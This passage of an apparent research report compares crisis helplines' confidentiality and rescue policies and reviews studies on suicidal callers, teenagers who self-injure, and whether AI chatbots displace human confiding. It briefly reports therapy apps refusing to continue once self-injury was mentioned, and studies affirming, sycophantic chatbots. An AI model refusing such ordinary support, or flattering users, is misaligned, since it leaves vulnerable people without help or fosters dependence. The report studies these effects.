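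This approach is easier when the fear rests on a mistake. If someone thinks their problem is too minor, an assistant can tell them that crisis lines also take calls from people who aren't in immediate danger. It can't truthfully promise the woman who fears the police that they will never come, because sometimes they do. It should tell her what it knows about that risk, then help her find someone she would be willing to contact.

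The assistant should also check that some referrals are safe before giving them. If it shows a hotline number in a prominent box to the woman whose partner hits her, he could see it over her shoulder. If she calls, the number could show up in her phone's history. The assistant should first ask whether she is alone, then help her think of another phone to use, perhaps at work or at a doctor's surgery.

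## What anonymous helplines show

People told secrets to strangers by telephone long before chatbots existed. One of the first American suicide hotlines opened in the early 1960s with a single phone in the basement of a San Francisco tattoo parlour. Its founder, Bernard Mayes, wanted to offer "unconditional listening" from an "anonymous ear", as Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Problem With 988*. Helplines have since adopted different policies on what to do when an anonymous caller may be about to die.

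### What each line does when a caller is in danger

Suppose the patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist rings a helpline and says, "I'm going to end my life tonight."

Samaritans, the British listening charity, doesn't ask callers for their names. Its *How we safeguard vulnerable children and adults* sets out when the charity may tell someone else about a caller. For adults, this is mainly when they can't make their own decisions, for example because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. An adult who understands the risks and refuses an ambulance can still decide, so the volunteer would apparently go on listening. Samaritans treats all children as unable to decide. Whether the caller is an adult or a child, the charity can act only if it has information that identifies them.

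The American 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local crisis centres, would handle the call differently. Its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask every caller about suicide. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to agree with them on the least invasive plan that would keep them safe, such as having somebody drive them to hospital. If that fails, the counsellor must request emergency services, whether or not the caller consents. Supervisors must be available at all hours, and they review every such request afterwards.

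Active rescue means sending emergency services to a caller, with or without consent. 988 dropped the term from its policy in December 2022, but a former crisis line director told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

Trans Lifeline, whose operators are all trans, would send nobody unless the patient asked. In *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, the organisation explains that it calls the authorities only when the caller asks, when there is a credible threat to a third party, or when child-abuse law requires it. It argues that police and hospitals often mistreat trans people, and that a poor caller can lose their home over an ambulance bill. Its young callers also describe how rescues by other lines outed them as trans to their families, and some became homeless as a result. The sixteen-year-old would face a similar danger if he told a helpline that he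 was gay and suicidal and the police came to his parents' home.

Childline, a British service for children and teenagers, may tell someone if a caller's life is in danger. Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* also makes exceptions when the abuser is someone such as a teacher, who could hurt other children, and when another child is being hurt and can't speak up. Abuse by a parent is not automatically an exception, so Childline can keep some things confidential that a teacher would have to pass on. Childline's *Ask Sam letter* told a child that the service would never tell parents or carers what a caller had said. Parents could still learn that something was wrong if an ambulance came to the house.

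Stop It Now takes calls from people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children, as well as from relatives and professionals. It protects callers' confidentiality mainly by not finding out who they are. According to Stop It Now's *Helpline* page, advisers can't see callers' telephone numbers, and those who answer online chats can't see IP addresses. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity behind the British line, explains in *Signposting to our helpline* that staff will inform the relevant agencies if callers identify themselves and then reveal a crime or a risk of harm to anyone. Advisers explain the confidentiality policy at the start of each call, so callers can decide what to reveal.

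People who are about to take drugs alone can call an overdose line and consent in advance to emergency help. The caller gives a location, and the operator stays on the phone and sends an ambulance if the caller stops answering.

| Helpline | When only the caller is in danger | When someone else is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritans | Adults decide if they are able to; children may not | May contact services if it can identify the person at risk |
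| 988 Lifeline | Sends emergency services as a last resort, even without consent | May contact emergency services if the risk is imminent |
| Trans Lifeline | Sends nobody unless the caller asks | Calls the authorities about a credible threat, or if child-abuse law requires it |
| Childline | May tell someone if the child's life is in danger | May tell someone if the caller is seriously hurting another person, or if another child can't speak up |
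| Stop It Now | Informs agencies if it has identifying details | Informs agencies if it has identifying details |

All five helplines are prepared to break confidentiality to protect somebody else. They disagree mostly about callers who endanger only themselves, especially adults who understand what they are doing. A company that reports a user's plan to attack a former girlfriend therefore follows a rule most helplines would recognise, but helplines have no agreed rule for a suicidal user who wants nobody told.

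### How often 988 sends help without consent

The best figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024). Christopher Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that administers 988. He pooled reports from one group of crisis centres for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. The centres sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of about 1.97 million calls (2.0%). They recorded 16,402 of these dispatches as involuntary, or about one for every 120 calls.

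988 Lifeline tells the public in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* that over half of its dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's figures, this is true only if you leave out the cases where responders couldn't find the person. Of all dispatches, 43% were voluntary and 42% were involuntary. The records don't show whether the caller agreed to the rest.

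A caller like the patient is much more likely than most 988 callers to have emergency services sent against their wishes, because most callers are not close to suicide. Drapeau describes a study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues of 491 calls in 2012 from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation in 19.1% of these calls and without it in 24.6%.

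The chance that a helpline sends help without the caller's cooperation also depends on who answers. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a research review, reports that volunteers in Gould's study were more likely than paid staff to do this (odds ratio 2.31). Counsellors who worked more shifts did it less often. At four centres in 2007, the share of calls that led to any rescue ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Drapeau's more recent totals are incomplete because the number of centres reporting to him fell from 92 to 20 over the four years.

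Leigh and colleagues, whose report Trans Lifeline helped to fund, believe the official 2% is far too low. They cite a 2022 survey of state crisis lines in which police were sent on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey included lines outside 988, and a few states with very high rates pulled up the average. The median was 2.0%, counting only police, so 988's figure may be somewhat low but is probably not far too low. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. They repeatedly asked for data on what happens to people after a rescue, including how many end up in hospital, and the agency that oversees 988 sent them none.

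988's strict rule came about because counsellors had been doing too little. When Brian Mishara and colleagues listened to calls in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of these callers. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not try to rescue the caller. These findings prompted the guidelines on imminent risk. In Gould's 2012 study, emergency services went out in 77% of calls with an attempt in progress.

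That is a good reason to have a rule for attempts already under way. It is less clear that the rule should also apply to someone who is only talking about suicide, because a counsellor has to guess what that person will do. Drapeau himself notes that different counsellors may judge the same caller differently. Some of the people they send help to would have survived anyway, and nobody has run a study that could show how many would have died.

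### The fear of police

Many more people fear a rescue than experience one. In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. CBS News, citing the same poll, reported that around one in five worried about the police or hospital, so the result may depend on how strong a worry has to be to count. The poll also didn't measure how many people avoided 988 because of these worries.

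Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people comes closer to that question. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. Trans Lifeline also reports that about a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency workers because of a crisis call. That seems too high if only about 30% had ever called, unless the figure includes calls made by other people or covers only those who had called. The result about feeling unsafe is more believable, but it comes from an organisation already committed to its policy.

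Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people and interviewed 26 who had been through mental health crises. One of them has suicidal thoughts most of the time and calls hotlines to keep the thoughts from becoming dangerous, but said counsellors began treating the call as an emergency when they heard the word "suicide". Others said they weighed what to reveal, much as victims of partner violence did after a warning about mandatory reporting. One said that being asked "if I'm safe" suggested the counsellor wanted reassurance, and that "those are the calls that I might hang up on".

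An advocacy project is likely to attract people with bad experiences, so these accounts can't show how common they are. They do suggest that asking every caller about suicide can put off those who know what an honest answer might lead to, even though it protects callers who would never have raised the subject.

Trans Lifeline also says many callers wouldn't discuss even ordinary things, such as walking the dog, without an assurance that nobody would call the authorities. A rescue policy meant for a few emergencies can therefore affect conversations that have nothing to do with suicide.

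### Whether callers feel better afterwards

Much of what we know about helplines comes from silent monitoring, in which researchers listen to live calls and rate how the caller changes. Mishara and colleagues rated 1,431 calls to an American network this way in 2003 and 2004. Callers improved on average, though on many measures they didn't change significantly. Calls went better, and fewer people hung up, when the helper showed empathy and respect.

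Some helpers were alarmingly bad. Helpers failed to ask half the callers about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% of calls fell below the researchers' minimum standard. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Twice, the researchers had to arrange a rescue because the helper hadn't. Helplines have changed a lot since then, and 988 now requires counsellors to ask about suicide on every call. Still, any comparison between an assistant and a trained counsellor should take into account that some callers got poor help.

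In a later study of 1,206 calls in Quebec, Mishara and colleagues rated how close callers were to acting on suicidal thoughts. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 8% and stayed the same in 76%. The lowest point on the scale was thinking about suicide without a plan, so callers who began there could not be rated as improving. Urgency rose in 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours of experience, compared with 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers.

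In the strongest experiment, Gould and colleagues introduced a suicide-intervention course to American crisis centres at different times, in random order, and monitored 1,507 calls between 2008 and 2009. By the end of the call, callers who spoke to a counsellor with the training were more likely to seem less suicidal (odds ratio 1.74) and more hopeful (1.35). This shows that a listener's skill affects how a call ends, but everyone in the trial reached a counsellor, so it can't show how callers would have done without one.

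Other studies have followed callers for longer. John Kalafat and colleagues measured the distress of 1,617 crisis callers and reached about half of them again, on average 13 days later. Distress fell during the call and had fallen further by the follow-up. About 12% of those reached had thought about suicide since calling. Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up calls from a crisis centre. About 80% said those calls had stopped them from killing themselves, according to a 2026 review of 24 suicide prevention studies by Spahn and colleagues.

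These results are encouraging, but people tend to call a helpline at their worst moment, and most would feel somewhat better two weeks later even if no one had answered. Only a control group could separate the effect of the call from ordinary recovery, and researchers can hardly leave suicidal callers unanswered to create one. The Dutch trial *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* also notes this difficulty.

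Researchers also lose touch with many callers. In Quebec, they had follow-up results for only 8.7% of the original sample after one week. A Chinese study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, lost only 17.2% of 2,000 callers over a year, but those callers were more likely to have had a strong intention to die when they first called. If other studies lose the same kind of caller, their results overstate how well callers do afterward.

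Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the 33 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias. The only study with a low risk of bias found that older people in Hong Kong who used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of others their age, which mainly shows that the line reached people in danger. Spahn and colleagues found consistent short-term relief from telephone and text services in more recent work, but they call for more randomised trials.

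### Whether anonymity reaches people who have told nobody

Asking people who they are seems to drive some of them away. Spahn and colleagues report that many visitors to a Canadian suicide prevention website left when they were asked for personal information before they could reach a counsellor. Some may have just disliked filling in a form, but people with a secret have more reason than most to leave when asked who they are.

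The Stop It Now helpline is a harder test, because few people have more to fear from exposure than its callers. Brown, Jago and colleagues (2014) evaluated the British line in *Call to keep children safe from sexual abuse*. In 2012–13, 48% of callers had committed a sexual offence, and 8% had not but worried that they might. Most of the people interviewed about their own behaviour had called after the police arrested them. By then other people already knew, and some callers felt relieved that they could finally talk about it.

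Before their arrest, some callers had been terrified of what would happen if they told anyone. A few had visited their family doctor intending to confess, then lost their nerve. Others had never heard of the helpline or didn't think they were doing anything wrong. Callers most often heard about the line from the police, which helps explain why so many had already been caught. Anonymity does little for people who don't know a service exists or don't yet think they need it.

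Brown and colleagues may also have missed the callers whom anonymity helped most. Someone who rang before anyone knew about his behaviour would be less likely to agree to an interview than someone the police had already arrested. Many who tried to call didn't get through. In the year to March 2014, the line answered 6,222 calls and missed 26,392. The missed calls include repeat attempts, and one woman remembered trying every five minutes.

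An assistant has an advantage here because people already use it for other things and it always answers. Someone who would never look up a helpline for people attracted to children might mention the attraction in the middle of a conversation about something else. The assistant could then tell him that the helpline exists and that its advisers can't see his number.

It is also unclear how often an anonymous call leads to other help. Fewer than half of the callers in Gould's study followed up a referral to mental health care. Hoffberg and colleagues report that 77% of callers in that sample who were already in treatment did so, compared with 26% of those who weren't. Callers without health insurance were also less likely to follow up. People who have told nobody are presumably less likely to be in treatment, so the overall figure probably overstates how often they would follow up a referral.

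American veterans did much better. Peter Britton and colleagues matched 13,444 referrals from the Veterans Crisis Line with medical records. Even among callers who hadn't recently used the veterans' health service, 71% saw someone there in person within a week. But the researchers could match the records only because these callers had identified themselves and the line referred them to a single health service set up to treat veterans. The result is a good argument for arranging care directly, though callers have to give up their anonymity for that to happen.

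Childline lets callers put off that choice. A child can talk for as long as they like without giving a name, and later ask a counsellor to speak to a teacher, a relative or a social worker for them. The counsellor doesn't need to know who the child is until then. This is close to the third view of what an assistant should do, with the important addition of a person who can contact someone for the child.

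### Why some teenagers prefer an AI

Between May 2024 and April 2025, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves on at least two days in the previous month (*Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, 2026). The researchers asked about coping and technology in general, and began asking everyone about AI only after several early participants had brought it up.

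Most of the teenagers had been in therapy at some point, but three of the nine who were still in it had not told their therapist about the self-injury. Several feared that a therapist would have to tell their parents. One girl said that telling people was terrifying because "you know that they have to tell other people". Another participant lied on every mental health questionnaire because the forms treated self-injury as a sign of suicidal thoughts, which wasn't true in their case.

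That participant would face the same problem on 988. If a caller says they have harmed themselves that day, the counsellor must find out whether a suicide attempt is in progress. This makes sense for a suicide prevention service, but a teenager who injures herself to get through an exam week may only want to talk about the exams.

The teenagers found ChatGPT and similar tools easier because they didn't have to worry about bothering anyone and could ask questions that seemed too embarrassing to ask a person, such as how to look after their skin. One said, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." The girl who was afraid of people telling others found AI more "personable" than 988, though she also thought it offered less emotional connection than a person. This was one participant's remark, and Ramirez and colleagues didn't compare the two services.

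Some of their complaints about AI were the same as their complaints about adults. One participant tried therapy apps, which refused to continue once she mentioned self-injury. Another wanted specific advice at an intense moment but got suggestions to confide in a friend or keep a journal. An assistant that treats every mention of self-injury as a suicidal emergency may lose these users for the same reason a helpline does.

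Ramirez and colleagues excluded anyone who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan and intended to act on it, so we can learn little from the interviews about teenagers in the greatest danger. The researchers did not require parents' permission, because many of these teenagers had never told their parents. But each participant had to name a trusted adult whom the researchers could contact in an emergency, and learned beforehand what would lead to a call. Teenagers who had no such adult, or refused to name one, could not take part. The arrangement resembles Trusted Contact, and it worked for these 21 participants partly because they could choose someone other than a parent.

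### How far an assistant resembles a helpline

Anonymous helplines and AI assistants both let people talk to a stranger who will not gossip about them. The most important difference is that a helpline often can't identify its callers, while the company behind an assistant usually can identify its users. Stop It Now can honestly tell a caller that nobody will be able to report him if he keeps his name to himself. An assistant can't say the same to someone who has signed in with an email address and pays by card, because the company has his name even if he leaves it out of his messages.

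Helplines and AI companies also make decisions about outside help differently. Before sending an ambulance, a 988 counsellor has to talk to the caller and try to agree on something less drastic, and can ask a supervisor for advice during the call. OpenAI's reviewers, who decide whether to alert a trusted contact, read the conversation but don't take part in it, so they can't ask the patient what "tonight" meant or whether a friend is already on the way. A trained counsellor who joined the conversation, as Holly Wilcox proposed, could ask, though AI users disagree sharply about being connected to a human at once.

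Helplines also limit how much people use them. Stop It Now ends a first call after 45 minutes and later ones after 30, and its advisers agree on steps for the caller to take between calls. Samaritans was designed for one-off support, though many people ring repeatedly, as *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* notes. Samaritans' *Privacy statement* says the charity monitors how often the same person makes contact and may restrict their access.

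Some of these limits exist because helplines have too few people to answer the phones, which isn't a problem for an assistant. It would be cruel to cut the patient off at three in the morning to match a helpline's timetable. But the practice of agreeing on a step to take before the next call is worth copying. The assistant could end a conversation with the married man by asking what he will do before they next discuss his drinking, and he might say he'll ring the surgery on Monday.

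Helplines and AI assistants differ less in what they remember than people might expect. Childline's counsellors write notes that the next counsellor can read. Samaritans volunteers record details when they arrange to call somebody back, so that whoever rings is up to date. But helpline staff use their notes only when the person gets in touch for support, whereas an assistant with memory can bring up a secret in an unrelated conversation. It would be safer for the assistant to recall a secret only when the user returns to the subject.

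An assistant that recommends helplines should also know their rules, because the rules are why some users haven't called. If the patient lives in the United States and is afraid of the police, the assistant can explain that most 988 calls end without emergency services, but that counsellors may send them without consent if they believe someone is about to die. It shouldn't quote the one in 120 figure as if it applied to the patient, whose own risk could be much higher. If the patient is trans, the assistant can mention that Trans Lifeline has a different rule. Some people will use this information to avoid a rescue they need, while others will make a call they would otherwise have been too frightened to make.

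## Whether the AI takes the place of human contact

Substitution is the use of an AI in place of human contact that would otherwise have happened. An assistant can explain to a frightened user what a helpline will do and still leave them less inclined to call it, because they have already had a good conversation. Laura Reiley thinks ChatGPT did something like this to her daughter.

Surveys can't easily show whether an AI has replaced human contact. Imagine three women with eating disorders who give the same survey answers: each talks to an AI about her disorder most evenings and has told nobody else. Without the AI, Anna would have told her sister by now. Beth has fallen out with her family and would have told no one. Carla is using the AI to work out what to say to her own sister, whom she will tell in June. The AI has taken the place of a person only for Anna, since Beth had nobody to tell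 and Carla is preparing to tell someone.

To distinguish Anna from Beth, researchers would need to know what each would have done without AI. They can't find this out for either woman, but they can randomly assign many similar people to use an AI or not, then count how many in each group confide in another person. To recognise Carla, they would have to follow up with her in June and ask whom she has told. People can also move from one pattern to another. Beth might make a friend in the autumn and still tell only the AI out of habit.

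### Taking AI away

The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message from another device.

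Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI had more contact with others in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became less lonely (by 0.10). Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. These effects are small, and neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly.

Hardly any of this involved confiding. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. In the two-week group, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and about 8% mentioned asking people for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe.

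Participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks earned an $80 bonus. Dropout was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), though the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary use of AI somewhat reduces people's human contact.

It doesn't show whether anyone told a secret, but it could matter indirectly. If the married man asks ChatGPT instead of his wife how long to roast a chicken, they spend a little less time together in the kitchen, and she has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

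### Adding a chatbot

Other trials gave people a chatbot to use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned participants either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice.

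Two larger trials compared styles of chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how much it tried to befriend British adults. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) mainly compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with one that stayed neutral.

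| Comparison | People | Length | Effect on social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 183 | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| ChatGPT by text or voice | 981 | 28 days | Slightly less socialising by the end, but no group without a chatbot |
| Friendly or distant chatbot | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, not significant |
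| Affirming or neutral chatbot | 1,364, including two other groups | 3 weeks | Time with others differed by 0.03 standard deviations, not significant |

The Replika trial is the only one of the four whose main comparison was with people who had no chatbot. It ended with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. After a week, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), but by day 21 there was no difference. The early result might mean that the app encouraged them to seek human contact, but a person who felt worse would give the same answers.

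In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day socialised less (a coefficient of −0.05) and felt lonelier (0.03) by the end. They chose how long to spend, so becoming isolated may have led some people to chat more. The decline in socialising across all groups was smaller (−0.02), and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain it.

Longer studies don't establish whether AI takes the place of human contact. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot for emotional conversations and 60 carried on as normal. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot, but also said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers a 12-week study of 50 older people living alone, but both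 groups in that study used a voice assistant, and the reported results were about loneliness and depression.

Taking AI away had a clearer effect than adding it, perhaps because giving up an assistant altogether is a much bigger change. Nearly half of the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so another five minutes a day was a small increase. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell most among people who had been using ChatGPT longest.

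### The people these trials did not look for

None of these trials set out to recruit people who were hiding something. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to give Replika sensitive information. This was sensible for the participants' security, but it ruled out most of what our four users would want to say.

An average can easily hide harm to a small group. Suppose one participant in ten had a serious secret, and the chatbot reduced those participants' contact with others by 0.3 standard deviations while nobody else changed. The average would fall by 0.03 standard deviations, too little for even the largest of these trials to detect. A benefit to people like Carla would be just as hard to detect.

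### People who already rely on AI for support

Surveys of existing users sample people more like those this report is about, but they can't show what would have happened without the AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and got follow-up responses from 439 of them about a year later. At the follow-up, those who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with people in person (standardised coefficient −0.15), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

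This is consistent with chatbots replacing human contact, but the team asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether contact fell after people began confiding in chatbots or had been low all along. Disclosing a lot at the start did not predict heavier chatbot use a year later, which it might have done if confiding led people to use chatbots more. Users with lower well-being were also more likely to answer the second survey, though the team tried to correct for this.

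*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,090 people in China into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who relied on it most for comfort and company scored about half as high on support received from people as the 154 who got little support of any kind from AI. They also reported the least need for human support and were the least likely to seek it. Perhaps AI had met that need, or perhaps they had always kept to themselves. The gap in support from people is about two and a half standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for a survey of this kind, so the study should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

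Isolation may be both a cause and a result of AI use in the same person. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could then deepen their disconnection from others.

Interviews give a better idea of what it is like to lack someone to talk to. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI for companionship for four months to five years. One had been hurt while dating and valued a safe companion because "there isn't anybody else here". Another, recently divorced, dealt with over a hundred people a day at work but missed talking to somebody who knew them well. A third had friends but went to the AI at two in the morning with worries that seemed too repetitive to share with them again.

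That third person is the hardest to classify. No friend would have been awake, so the AI filled a gap that night. But a friend who heard the same worry for the fifth time might have realised how serious it was. Eom and Renner found that some people's use grew while others' held steady or declined, so a single interview or survey may not reflect a person's use over time. They also recruited from Reddit forums for enthusiasts, where people who had stopped using AI are presumably rare.

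### Whether AI replaces therapy

Most people who write on Reddit about using AI for mental health describe it as a supplement to therapy, according to Drexel University (2026), whose researchers drew on millions of posts. A survey from October 2025 asked what people actually do, which may differ from how they describe it.

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. The 511 who used AI for their mental health and had ever seen a professional said whether they now saw professionals more or less often than before they started using AI for this.

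| | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| In therapy now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In therapy only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

The figure for heavy users doesn't show that AI made them stop therapy. Someone who finished therapy because it had worked and then started using ChatGPT would truthfully answer "less often". Looking only at people still in therapy avoids this problem but leaves out anyone who quit therapy for an AI. The answers also rely on people's memories rather than appointment records. The fairest conclusion is that AI use is associated with less therapy for some people and more for others.

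Questions about appointments also miss what matters most for the patient who hides suicidal thoughts from their therapist. This patient goes every Thursday and would answer "about the same". If the AI has replaced anything, it is the discussion of one topic in those sessions. To detect this, a survey would have to ask what people have stopped telling their therapist, or what they now tell an AI but have never told their therapist.

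### How secrecy could strengthen substitution

Secrecy could make substitution worse in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The relief of telling an AI may remove the pressure to tell another person. In one of their shorter experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a personal situation, name someone they would normally consult about it, and then discuss it with a chatbot. Compared with people given a neutral chatbot, those given an affirming one felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand (by 0.18).

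An effect of 0.26 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the affirming chatbot would feel more talked out about 57% of the time. The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they later consulted anyone. Because both groups used an AI, it also didn't compare talking to a chatbot with not talking at all. Every participant had a confidant in mind and an ordinary dilemma to discuss. Someone like Anna, who is nervous about telling her sister, might need less of an excuse to put it off, but that is an extrapolation.

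Fears of rejection may also last longer if nobody tests them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests that talking to a human stranger can correct such fears, but it doesn't show what happens over months to someone who talks only to an AI. Kelly Ziemer, a psychotherapist quoted in Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*, worries that people who process their feelings mainly with a chatbot may not learn to have hard conversations. This is a clinical opinion, which the survey reported in the article did not test.

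Finally, nobody else may notice that the user is relying on the AI more and more. A husband can remark that his wife is always on the phone to her sister only if he knows about the calls. Sophie Rottenberg's family and friends learned of her conversations with an AI only after her death. This argument rests on reasoning and a few such cases. If it is right, perhaps only an assistant with memory could detect that a user has returned to the same secret every night for a month.

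Secrecy also makes the AI less likely to displace human contact, because the more determined someone is to tell nobody, the less likely it is that they would have talked to a person without the AI.

### What the assistant does

An assistant seems more likely to take the place of human contact if it ends each reply with an invitation to say more, or tells the user that it understands them as nobody else does. The friendly chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed some of this behaviour, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own and signalling that it was invested in the user. After four weeks, its users felt better understood than users of the distant version (by 10 points out of 100), were sadder when conversations ended (6 points) and were keener to seek AI companionship in future (6 points), but their social health was no different.

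That last result is reassuring, but it comes from only four weeks of short chatbot conversations with members of the general public. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly chatbot rather than the friendliest one, so a company can't avoid the problem just by removing the most gushing behaviour.

Affirmation also draws people to a chatbot. Over three weeks, users of the affirming chatbot became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to people close to them. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. In another experiment, 55% of people offered three chatbot styles wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style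 is unlikely to solve the problem.

An assistant might lower the risk by asking about the people in a user's life, because this keeps them in the conversation. None of these trials tested this, and the survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* could not show whether users contacted a friend before or after an assistant suggested it. The wording would matter too. The sixteen-year-old might hear "Who else knows?" as the start of an argument for telling his parents, while "Is there anyone you feel relaxed around?" lets him mention a friend's older brother without committing to anything.

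Remembering a user's plan to tell someone differs from remembering the secret itself, because the assistant can follow up on the plan. Suppose the married man said in May that he would tell his wife about his drinking once he had seen the doctor. When he next brings up his drinking, the assistant could ask, "You were thinking of telling her after the appointment. Is that still the idea?" Without memory, he could make the same plan every month and the assistant would never ask whether he had carried it out. Kirk and colleagues found that access to past conversations made no difference to social health, but their chatbot used those conversations for general personalisation, not to follow up on users' plans.

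If he has changed his mind, the assistant should drop the subject, because a user who expects questions about his wife every time he mentions alcohol may stop mentioning alcohol.

### When the alternative is silence

The strongest counterargument is that, without the AI, many people would have told nobody. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 13% of respondents said they usually turn to no one with mental health concerns, and 15% had no close friend to confide in. Nearly a quarter of the people in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Taking the AI away from people like these may only remove the one place where they talk about their problems. People who gave up ChatGPT asked their relatives for recipes, but that doesn't show they would have told them about something as private as an affair.

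People who tell nobody this month may still tell somebody later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month 3% of the people still keeping a certain kind of secret tell another person. On any given evening, someone who didn't confide in the AI would be by far most likely to tell nobody, but about 31% of the group would tell another person within a year. If confiding in an AI halved the monthly rate, only about 17% would. The AI could therefore take the place of silence on almost every night of the year and still displace a good deal of human contact by the end of it. Short trials are poorly suited to detecting this effect, because after three weeks people who confided in an AI and people who didn't would differ by only about one disclosure per hundred people.

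The rate could just as easily rise if enough users are like Carla. It must also vary a great deal with what the user has to fear. The sixteen-year-old has good reason to wait until he has left home, so an AI that makes waiting bearable does him little harm, provided he stays open to telling a safe friend. The married man lives with someone who would probably be kind, and the patient sees a therapist every week. Either of them might speak up on a bad enough day, but the AI could make it easier for them to get through that day without doing so.

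An assistant can ask a user, "If you couldn't talk to me about this, who would you tell?", though it can't test the answer in a trial. Anna might name her sister, and she and the assistant could then discuss whether to tell her. Beth would say nobody. She may be too pessimistic, as people often are about how others will respond, but the assistant would at least know not to keep suggesting that she talk to a family she no longer speaks to.
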